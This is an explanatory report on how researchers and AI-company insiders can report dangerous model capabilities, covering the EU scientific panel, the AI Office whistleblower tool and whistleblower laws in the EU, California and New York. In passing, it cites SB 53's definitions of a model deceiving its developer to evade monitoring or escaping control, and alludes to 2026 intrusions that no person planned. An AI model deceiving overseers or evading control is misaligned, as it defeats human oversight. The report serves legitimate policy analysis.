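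The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November mention no qualified alert, and no news outlet appears to have reported one. The panel may still have issued one in confidence. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material, but the regulation's list of what it must publish does not include alerts, so a researcher whose evidence led to one might never find out.

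The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also show that the panel can influence an investigation without issuing an alert. This may be a more realistic aim for an outsider. A panel member who has seen a worrying result could suggest that the Office ask a developer about it, which is a much smaller step than asking 30 colleagues to endorse a formal warning.

### Handing a dossier to a panel member

Suppose the researcher with the pathogen evidence knows a panel member and sends them the prompts, the outputs and the success rates. The member can read the material, ask for a replication and start preparing an alert. This seems to be allowed, since an alert may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. The researcher does not have to be a downstream provider or show that the developer breached Article 55, so neither obstacle in the complaint procedures applies.

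The member is free to ignore the dossier. Apart from expenses, the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who took it up would be working unpaid. A professor with a full teaching load may reasonably decide that checking several hundred transcripts from a stranger is too much, and is more likely to make time for a colleague whose work they already trust.

Panel members must keep secret any confidential information they acquire "as part of their work in the scientific panel". It is debatable whether this covers a file that a researcher sends to a friend on the panel, at a personal address, before the panel has begun any work on the subject. The researcher should ask the member to treat the file as panel business and to involve the Secretariat early.

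It would also be sensible to start with a summary that leaves out the dangerous prompts. A panel member would have to show colleagues at least some of the evidence before they voted, and the secure interface is for sending finished alerts to the AI Office. If the full prompts were shared by ordinary email, up to 60 people might receive copies that none of them needed to judge the summary.

Once the panel is working on the matter, confidentiality may prevent the member from telling the researcher whether the panel is considering an alert, what it has learned from the developer or why it dropped the subject. The researcher might then publish the findings because they believe nothing is happening, while officials are preparing an evaluation.

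If the case later leads to proceedings for a fine, going through the panel could give the researcher some extra protection from being identified to the developer, without guaranteeing it. Under the July 2026 rules, the developer's right to see the Commission's file does not cover the panel's internal documents and correspondence. But the Commission can still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, and it's unclear whether an outsider's dossier becomes an internal document when a panel member attaches it to an alert.

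Personal connections can also create conflicts of interest. Members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Applicants had to declare their current investments and any jobs, consultancy work and research support from the previous five years. The declarations are public, so a developer could easily find out that a member and the source of the evidence work at the same institute or have the same funder.

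Such a connection could make an alert look like one research group's campaign, even though it doesn't make the evidence wrong and will be common in a field this small. The member could disclose the relationship to the Secretariat, which is responsible for managing conflicts of interest, and ask somebody else to lead the work. An independent replication would help even more. Article 68(4), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, bars members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, so the researcher can offer evidence but should not expect a say in what the panel does with it.

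Access is also unequal, because any researcher can find the members' names and write to them, but those who know a member personally have a better chance of a reply. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country can have more than three. These rules spread the contacts across Europe but don't help a researcher who has no professional network. Language may be another barrier, because the panel generally works in English, whereas the complaint forms accept every official EU language.

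Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that one panel member, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, has become Lead Scientific Adviser in the AI Office. Researchers who know him can reach officials more directly than most. This may help the Office get good evidence quickly, but other researchers with equally good evidence lack that access.

### What the Commission changed in the rules

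The Commission invited comments on its draft regulation in the autumn of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) asked for alerts to be easier to issue and more public. The Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international professional society, responded with *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), which dealt mainly with who should sit on the panel. The table compares the two organisations' requests with the regulation the Commission adopted in March 2025.

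| Request | Who made it | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Issue alerts by a simple majority instead of a qualified one | Future of Life Institute | Simple majority of members |
| Always consult civil society, academia and industry when preparing an alert | Future of Life Institute | Hearings are optional |
| Publish alerts without identifying the model or provider | Future of Life Institute | No explicit duty to publish alerts |
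| Publish a summary of the AI Office's decision on each alert | Future of Life Institute | No such duty |
| Define the panel's work in more detail before limiting its size | ACM | At most 60 members, with the number for each term based on expected workload |
| Consider expertise beyond science and technology, such as ethics, law and behavioural science | ACM | Sociotechnical expertise counts, as does expertise in fundamental rights where appropriate |
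| Reconsider the limit of three experts per country where rare skills are needed | ACM | Limit kept |

The simple majority was the most important of the Institute's recommendations to be adopted, although its comments may not have caused the change. It had argued that a higher threshold made little sense because an alert does not automatically lead to any designation, and that deadlock could keep critical information from the Office. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported that the provisions on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency had changed significantly from the draft.

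Compulsory consultation would have helped outside researchers more, because the panel would have had to consult people outside it before every alert. The panel would still have chosen whom to ask and when, and urgent alerts would have taken longer. Neither organisation asked for an address where people could send unsolicited evidence.

Another approach is to put outside researchers on the panel. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, argued in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* for choosing people who had uncovered the capabilities and risks of models while working outside the leading companies. Zenner also criticised the national quotas, which member states had pressed the Commission to include. Better appointments would make it more likely that someone on the panel understood an outsider's evidence, but even a well-chosen panel of 60 people cannot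 study every model and every risk.

### Invitations to experts

The largest of the Commission's several other sources of expertise is the Advisory Forum, which it appointed on the same day as the panel. La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea* reports that the Forum's 174 members came from more than 700 applications. They represent academia, civil society and industry, and several EU agencies and standards bodies have permanent seats, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The Forum advises on subjects such as technical standards and problems in applying the Act. A member could mention a researcher's findings there, but only the scientific panel can issue qualified alerts under Article 90.

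The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list for later cases, choose members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procurement procedure. Before appointing someone, it must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which could count against experienced testers who earn their living from developers. The Commission does not appear to have published an open call yet.

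Appointed evaluators can get far better access to a model than an ordinary researcher can, but they start work after the Office has decided to examine that model. A place on the list would not give a researcher the right to open a case about their own findings.

The AI Office also invites experts to workshops. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, sought people to discuss how qualified and independent developers should require outside evaluators to be. Applicants had nine days to respond. The Office chose them for their experience of testing models or their published work on governance. Relevant members of its Network of Evaluators, which grew out of workshops in 2024 and 2025, could use a simpler application. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* invited senior developers, investors and other specialists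 to a forum on Europe's competitiveness, sovereignty and security.

On 27 November 2026 the Office announced an online workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about how evaluators should qualify, what they should be able to see, and when a developer may delay or redact their reports. The Office chooses participants based on the proposals they submit.

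The pathogen researcher could help that discussion by explaining, for example, why tests through a public interface had missed something that an evaluator with internal access would have found. But the workshop is about how to conduct evaluations, so a report that a particular model is dangerous would be out of place. Including one in a proposal could also be unsafe, because the Office plans to combine the submissions into a document for the participants.

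Timing is also a problem. A researcher who makes a discovery in February cannot submit it to a workshop that took place in January, and may wait months for another call on a relevant subject. A standing route would let researchers submit evidence when they found it, even about risks officials had not thought to ask about. It would also be open to people without the reputation or published proposals that help applicants get into a workshop.

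## Protected reports by insiders in the EU

Insiders already have a permanent channel for sending evidence to the AI Office, which outside researchers lack. The AI Act Whistleblower Tool, launched on 24 November 2025, lets them report evidence about a developer anonymously. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected many of them from retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act. This protection has different conditions from the tool, so some people who can use the tool are not protected if their employer finds out.

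### The AI Act Whistleblower Tool

The tool is for people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose AI model. It also covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, and Latvijas Banka lists deployers of those systems as well as providers. Staff, contractors, shareholders, managers and suppliers can all use the tool, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies and gave the Commission some advice on the tool's policies.

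The Commission invites reports about a provider's internal practices that may violate the Act, and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". These reports can cover much more than the complaint procedures allow. An employee can report that a developer failed to assess a systemic risk, which the general complaints tool excludes. The employee does not have to work for a downstream provider. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that the whistleblower tool takes reports about a company's internal governance, so an employee could describe how managers overruled the safety team.

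Insiders can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission, they can follow their report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox while remaining anonymous. Officials can therefore ask which version of a model the company tested or where it keeps the results, which they could not do with an unsigned letter. The evidence itself could still identify the insider, for example if only five people could open an attached document.

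AIWI reports that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. According to Pingen, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and decide within 14 whether the case is within its remit. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. It also offers advice on the process and refers cases outside its remit to national authorities.

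The Office made these promises voluntarily. The EU's whistleblowing law sets deadlines and confidentiality rules for "competent authorities", which it defines as national ones. AIWI calls the Office's decision to adopt the same confidentiality standards unprecedented for an EU body, but says it cannot verify how well they work. An insider who heard nothing for six months could complain to the European Ombudsman, but might not be able to enforce the deadline in court.

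The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many reports the tool has received or what came of them, so insiders have no public track record to help them decide whether to trust it. Member states must send the Commission annual statistics on reports to their own authorities if they hold those statistics centrally, but this duty does not extend to the AI Office. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, found that many states supply incomplete data.

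### Who qualifies for legal protection

A single sentence in the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the European Union's general whistleblowing law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to reports of infringements of the Act. Before August 2026, the Directive protected insiders who reported such infringements only if their report also concerned an area it already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

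Those older areas may still be useful, because a directive generally binds private employers only through national law. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for the Future of Life Institute's website, warned that some member states might be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblowing laws. In such a country, an employee who reported poor security around a model would be better protected if it also broke an older rule on network security. AIWI has argued that the Directive covered the AI Act from the start, because the Act is itself a product safety law. But the Directive protects product safety reports only if they concern the EU laws listed in its annex, so a court would have to find a link to one of those laws.

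To qualify, the reporter must have learned of the breach in a work-related context. Article 4 of the Directive covers current and former workers, self-employed people, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, managers, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. Job applicants qualify if they learned of the breach during recruitment. The breach may also be at another organisation that the reporter deals with through work. An engineer at a downstream provider could therefore probably make a protected report about the model's developer, even if the engineer's company did not want to complain about its supplier.

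The reporter must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it. According to the preamble, people keep their protection if they make an honest mistake, and their motives are irrelevant. They can report a reasonable suspicion without proof, but not unsubstantiated rumours or information that is fully public. An engineer who saw a manager delete a safety test from the release plan has reasonable grounds to suspect that nobody ran it, even if another team did, but one who heard about the deletion third-hand probably does not. Anyone who knowingly reports false information can face penalties.

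The report must concern a breach, which means conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the rules, including attempts to conceal such conduct. The report can also concern a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, so an employee who knows that the company is about to release a model without a required assessment can report this before the release.

Finally, the person reporting must use a channel that the Directive recognises. Private companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. Member states must encourage people to use it when the company can deal with the breach effectively and they see no risk of retaliation, but people may go straight to an authority instead. Under Article 6(4), people who report to an EU body such as the AI Office qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

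Koivula and Koch, writing before the AI Office's tool existed, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. Those authorities have binding deadlines and confidentiality duties, but they have no power over AI models, so they would have to pass the evidence on. NEIWA also found that some countries prohibit anonymous reports. For evidence about a model, the tool therefore looks like the better choice. Going directly to the police or a prosecutor calls for more caution, because NEIWA found that some countries do not protect people who do.

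Going public has stricter conditions. The law protects people who first reported to an authority and saw no appropriate action within the deadline for feedback. It also protects those with reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would probably not deal with it effectively. Under the preamble, telling journalists, elected officials or civil society groups counts as going public, so an engineer who emails a member of parliament may have to meet these conditions. Some countries have separate protections for people who talk to the press.

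### What the protection includes

National authorities must keep the reporter's identity confidential, along with any information that could reveal it. They may disclose it without consent only if the law requires this for an investigation or court case, for example to protect the accused company's rights of defence. They must normally warn the reporter first and explain their reasons in writing.

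A reporter's confidentiality is less certain in a case where the AI Office may fine a developer. The Office has promised not to share a reporter's identity without consent, but its procedural rules let the developer's outside advisers see nearly everything on the file. Reporting anonymously is safest, because the Office then has no name to disclose.

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, bad references, blacklisting and early termination of contracts, as well as threats and attempts to do these things. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, and companies that the reporter owns or works for.

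If a case goes to court, reporters need to show only that they made a report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds. Anonymous reporters have the same protection if they are later identified. They would still have to prove that they sent the report, which is a reason to keep access to the inbox. The employer might argue that it could not have retaliated because it didn't know who had reported it.

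The law works less well in practice. NEIWA found that national courts and authorities apply the reversed burden of proof unevenly, and that subtle retaliation, such as a stalled career, is especially hard to prove. It also found that whistleblowers lack effective interim measures, such as a power to suspend a dismissal immediately. According to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), all 27 member states had passed whistleblowing laws by April 2026, but none fully complied with the Directive. A JD Supra summary of the Commission's 2024 review mentions weaknesses in the rules on penalties and on exemptions from liability. These exemptions matter most to someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

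Under Article 21, reporters are not liable for breaking such an agreement, or for disclosing trade secrets, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Article 24 prevents employers from removing these rights by contract. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Where the Directive applies, such a clause cannot block a protected report even if the company has not renounced it.

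The protection also covers how the reporter obtained the evidence. The preamble's examples are copying company documents in breach of contract and reading a colleague's emails. But national criminal law still applies if the reporter committed a crime, such as hacking or trespassing, to get the evidence. Reporters should send no more than they need. An engineer could justify sending a test report that shows a missing evaluation, but would struggle to justify copying the model's weights, because the AI Office can demand those from the developer.

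National authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months, or six in justified cases, they must tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do, and why. If the authorities take no appropriate action by then, the reporter may go public. The same rule probably applies to reports to the AI Office, because Article 6(4) puts them on the same terms as reports to national authorities, but the deadline is written for national authorities.

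### A contracted tester with a confidentiality agreement

Suppose a freelance specialist tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives usable help with making a pathogen. The developer releases the model anyway, and its public safety report does not mention the finding. The tester's contract forbids them from discussing the work with anyone.

If EU law governs the contract, much of the tester's legal position is clear. The Directive covers self-employed people and contractors' staff, so the confidentiality agreement cannot stop the tester from giving the AI Office the information it needs to see the breach, and the developer may not cancel the contract early or blacklist the tester for doing so.

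The tester has to report as an individual, because the Directive defines a reporting person as a natural person. A testing company that sends its findings in its own name does not qualify, but if one of its employees makes the report, the protection against retaliation also covers the company.

It is unclear whether the developer may stop hiring the tester. The Directive's list of prohibited retaliation includes failure to renew a temporary employment contract, but doesn't mention failure to offer a freelancer new work. The list is not exhaustive and includes loss of business, so the tester has a case. But a developer can easily find other reasons to choose somebody else. Anonymity may not help much either, since the developer knows who ran the test.

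The tester may also be unsure whether there was a breach, because the developer could have added safeguards after the test. If the released model gives the same answers to the same prompts, the tester has much better grounds to suspect that the developer left a known risk unaddressed.

### A developer's employee in California

AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech agree that an employee in California can use the tool if the developer's model is within the AI Office's remit, but that the Office cannot protect the employee from retaliation. The Office's promise of confidentiality still applies. The lack of protection is a serious limitation because most of the leading developers are American and many of their employees with the best evidence work in California.

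Protection under the Directive doesn't depend on citizenship. Koivula and Koch explain that EU law must govern the working relationship, which would include someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract. They also think the Directive covers people based in the EU under a non-EU contract.

Other cases are less certain. A Californian employee might spend six months in the company's Paris office, learn of a breach there and lose their job after returning home. An employee of an Irish subsidiary who works in San Francisco for managers at the American parent company has a good claim against the subsidiary, but may find it difficult to enforce an Irish judgment against the parent.

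For an ordinary employee with a Californian contract, being sued by the developer for breaching the confidentiality agreement may be as serious a risk as dismissal. The employee cannot count on an American court to apply Article 21. American law may provide separate protection, so the employee should consult an American lawyer before sending any documents.

### An academic who finds a breach through research

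An academic who tests a model through its public interface and has no contract with the developer should assume the Directive does not protect them. Its preamble says that ordinary complainants and "citizen bystanders" do not need protection against retaliation, because they do not depend economically on the organisation they report. The tool is also open only to people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer, so the Office could turn the academic away. *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*, a German trade article, warns that fully independent researchers do not automatically get the protection that contractors have.

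The Directive arguably does protect the academic, because research is work and the Directive covers information that people acquire through their work activities, whatever the nature of those activities. A developer could also retaliate by closing the academic's account, which resembles cancelling a contract for services, a form of retaliation that the Directive lists. But the breach must have occurred at an organisation with which the academic was "in contact through his or her work", and using a public chatbot is a weak form of contact. The academic also lacks privileged access to information, and such access is one of the preamble's reasons for protecting people.

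The argument is stronger if the developer funded the academic's research, gave them early access to a model or included them in a testing programme. An academic who does paid consultancy for the developer is a contractor for that work. If they discover a breach while working on a separate project, it may be hard to tell whether the evidence came from that project or from the consultancy.

Some of NEIWA's members want to extend the Directive to anyone who knows about a violation, inside or outside a professional context. The Directive's reason for excluding bystanders makes sense for a member of the public who reports a shop, but it makes less sense for a researcher who needs continued access to a developer's models and could be sued for breaking its terms of use.

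### Dangers that may break no rule

The Commission invites people to use the tool to report activities that endanger health or public trust, but the Directive protects only those who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. An employee could therefore report a real danger through the tool and have no protection.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a developer knows about a serious danger and does nothing, an employee can therefore usually report it as a failure to mitigate a risk. The employee does not have to be right about the law, as long as their belief is reasonable.

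Disagreements about how much risk is acceptable are harder to classify as breaches. An engineer who knows that the company never tested a model for help with pathogens can point to a likely breach. Suppose instead that the engineer knows the company ran the test, got a worrying result and decided that the risk was acceptable. Under the code of practice by Samwald and colleagues, developers set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. If managers ignored those criteria, the engineer has good evidence of a breach. If they applied criteria that the engineer considers too lax, the engineer may only be disagreeing with their judgement. But according to the code, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, so the engineer could still reasonably believe that the criteria fell short of the law.

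A specialised biology model might be more dangerous than a chatbot, but if it is not a general-purpose model, its developer has no duty under Article 55. The requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses do not apply until December 2027, so an employee who reports an unsafe recruitment system before then may have to argue that a future breach is very likely.

Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model. The code covers models that developers are still building or using internally, and calls for risk assessments both before and after release. This supports an employee's belief that the duty applies, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The uncertainty matters in practice because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models.

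NEIWA found that people often cannot tell whether a concern is within the Directive's scope, which can discourage them from reporting it. The *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* by the EESC, an EU advisory body, records complaints that the scope is too narrow. NEIWA recommends a broader standard that covers serious wrongdoing, including breaches of national law, but this might still leave out a danger that breaks no law. California's SB 53, by contrast, protects some reports of specific and substantial dangers to public health.

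There is a reasonable case for requiring a breach. The requirement lets companies know when their staff may reveal confidential information, and it stops employees from publishing trade secrets over a disagreement about an uncertain risk. The case is much weaker for reports to the AI Office, which has to protect confidential information. A mistaken report there does the developer little harm, and a correct one might lead officials to evaluate a dangerous model.

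### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers who sign the code agree to promote a healthy risk culture. According to CSET, this includes letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk and committing not to retaliate against employees who disclose concerns about such risks to oversight authorities. The commitment applies even if there has been no breach, so it could help the engineer who thinks the company's criteria are too lax. The Future of Life Institute gives further examples from Measure 8.3 of the code, such as reminding workers every year of the company's whistleblower protection policy and publishing the policy on its website.

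The code does not bind developers that have not signed it, and it does not give employees a right to sue. It also does not replace the Directive's requirements, so a signatory's own policy cannot offer less protection than the law requires. If a signatory punished someone for reporting a risk, the AI Office could treat this as evidence that the company was not following the code. That might give some leverage to an employee in California, whom the Directive does not protect, but it would not get them their job back.

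## Protected reports by insiders in the United States

An employee in San Francisco or New York usually depends on American law for protection from retaliation, even when reporting to the EU's AI Office. No single federal law covers these employees. California and New York each protect some of them, under different conditions, and Congress has been considering a national law since May 2025.

### The OpenAI agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

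In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million of vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. A non-disparagement clause can silence people more completely than an ordinary confidentiality agreement because it can forbid criticism that reveals no secrets.

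In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that barred criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

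Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed the executive for sex discrimination against a male employee, not for raising those concerns. The executive denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The outcome of disputes like this depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof.

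### What SB 53 protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed on 29 September 2025, adds a whistleblower chapter to the state's Labor Code. The chapter applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

The chapter protects only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights if it causes injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.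 A specialist who tests whether models can help people make biological weapons clearly qualifies, but an engineer who makes training runs faster probably does not. The definition does not mention contractors, so the freelance tester who had a good claim under the EU Directive may have none here.

Covered employees may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that it shows a danger or a violation. The danger must be a specific and substantial one to public health or safety, and it must result from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

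- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already available in a similar form elsewhere. An employee who reports that a model explains how to make a pathogen should therefore be ready to show what the explanation adds to the published literature. A danger to ten people at a time doesn't qualify, however likely it is, and concerns about child safety usually wouldn't either.

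The violation must be of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the main part of SB 53. The Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also prohibits frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A covered employee could therefore report managers at a large developer for ignoring its published risk criteria. If the criteria were merely too lax, the employee would have to show a danger instead.

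Under SB 53, protected reports can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees may also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. Journalists and foreign regulators are not on the list, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not qualify. The law does not define "federal authority", and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts.

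The Attorney General has no duty under SB 53 to reply or investigate. The office may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law. But from 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports the office has reviewed. This should give insiders some idea of whether anyone uses the route. They have no similar information about the EU's tool.

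### The internal process, the burden of proof and the remedies

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a danger or violation, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Following this procedure will make it hard for a company to argue later that its leaders did not know about a reported danger or violation.

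A frontier developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. An agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign therefore could not stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, though it might still stop them from talking to a newspaper.

In court, the employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A company that dismissed a safety specialist soon after a report would need good records of the misconduct it gave as its reason.

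The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction, for example to block a dismissal while the case continues. This requires reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage other covered employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. NEIWA found that whistleblowers in the EU lack effective measures of this kind.

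An employee who sues successfully can recover reasonable attorney's fees. The chapter sets no scale of damages, but other remedies under state law remain available. SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, cover matters such as false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework, but not retaliation, so employees will usually have to enforce their protection against it themselves.

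### The dispute over who SB 53 leaves out

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Luskin (2025) also criticised the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credited it with recognising the need for a secure channel, protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights.

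The narrow definition of a covered employee is a serious weakness, because the first person to notice a dangerous capability may be an engineer debugging a product or someone who reads customer complaints. Employees may also be unsure whether they qualify, since that depends on the responsibilities the company assigns them. They might find out only when a judge rules on their case, long after they made the report.

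Defenders can answer that employees outside the definition keep their older rights. SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of the law, and confirms that the section covers violations of the new Act. They could add that people who assess risks for a living are the best judges of whether a test result is alarming, and that giving more people a right to disclose raises the chance that someone will reveal trade secrets by mistake.

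This is a good answer for violations, but not for dangers that break no law, because section 1102.5 does not cover them. The right to report those dangers is the most important thing SB 53 gave safety staff. The worry about trade secrets is also weak, as it is for reports to the EU's AI Office, because the reports go only to officials or people inside the company.

### New York's call for reports

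On 17 September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's secure whistleblower portal. She invited any worker with relevant inside knowledge to report and did not name a particular company, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). People can file anonymously.

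The office has had a whistleblower platform since 2019, although Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* presents the portal as new. When the platform opened, users had to download Tor, software that hides where a message comes from, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2019). Each person received a unique code for later correspondence. If the portal still works like this, it offers much the same anonymity as the EU's tool.

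The office can already use several laws against AI companies. Mondaq lists the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which the office can seek civil remedies for hacking. The federal law might apply to incidents like the break-ins of summer 2026, but it's uncertain how a court would apply it to an intrusion that no person had planned.

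### The legal protection behind the portal

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees in every industry from retaliation, which James's invitation does not do by itself. According to FindLaw's text of the section, an employer may not punish an employee for disclosing a practice that the employee reasonably believes breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The protection applies whatever the employee's job duties are, and it also covers former employees and individual contractors who are not employers themselves.

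The current wording took effect on 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. Before that, judges routinely dismissed claims if the violation did not endanger public health, according to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. An employee now needs to show either a violation or a danger.

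Section 740 accepts reports to a supervisor or to a wide range of public bodies, including Congress, state legislatures, courts, the police, and any federal, state or local agency. Before going to a public body, employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. They can skip this step if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
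- they reasonably believe that the employer would destroy or conceal evidence
- they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not act
- the practice could endanger a child, or telling the supervisor could lead to physical harm

An engineer who reports anonymously through the portal without telling a supervisor may lose the protection if the company later identifies them, unless one of these exceptions applies. Telling the supervisor first preserves the protection but makes it much easier to guess who wrote to the Attorney General.

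Employees have two years to sue and can ask for a jury trial. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for wilful or malicious violations, punitive damages. In other respects section 740 is weaker than SB 53. The employer can defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds, without having to meet a "clear and convincing" standard. If the claim had no basis, the judge can make the employee pay the employer's legal fees. Section 740 also does not expressly ban contracts that forbid disclosures, so a court might have to decide whether suing an employee over a confidentiality agreement counts as retaliation.

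### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version had a section protecting employees, contractors and others at frontier developers, but the legislature removed it in later amendments, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that the final law has no whistleblower protections. The removal matters less in New York than it would elsewhere because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects reports of dangers.

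The Act will give insiders more violations to report. Frontier developers will have to publish information about new models and report safety incidents, and the larger ones will also have to publish and implement a safety framework. An employee who knows that a company has abandoned part of its framework will be able to cite a specific state law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley.

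Specialists should also be available to read the reports. On 17 November James announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency, which will lead the office's enforcement of the Act and give technical advice on other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The Attorney General's whistleblower portal is different from the RAISE Portal mentioned in the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The RAISE Portal appears to be for developers' own filings with the state's financial regulator, which implements the Act.

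### Federal securities law and the 2024 complaint

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects government employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, but it doesn't cover anyone else. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly depend on the type of wrongdoing they report. In an example from Sayidali and colleagues, if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them.

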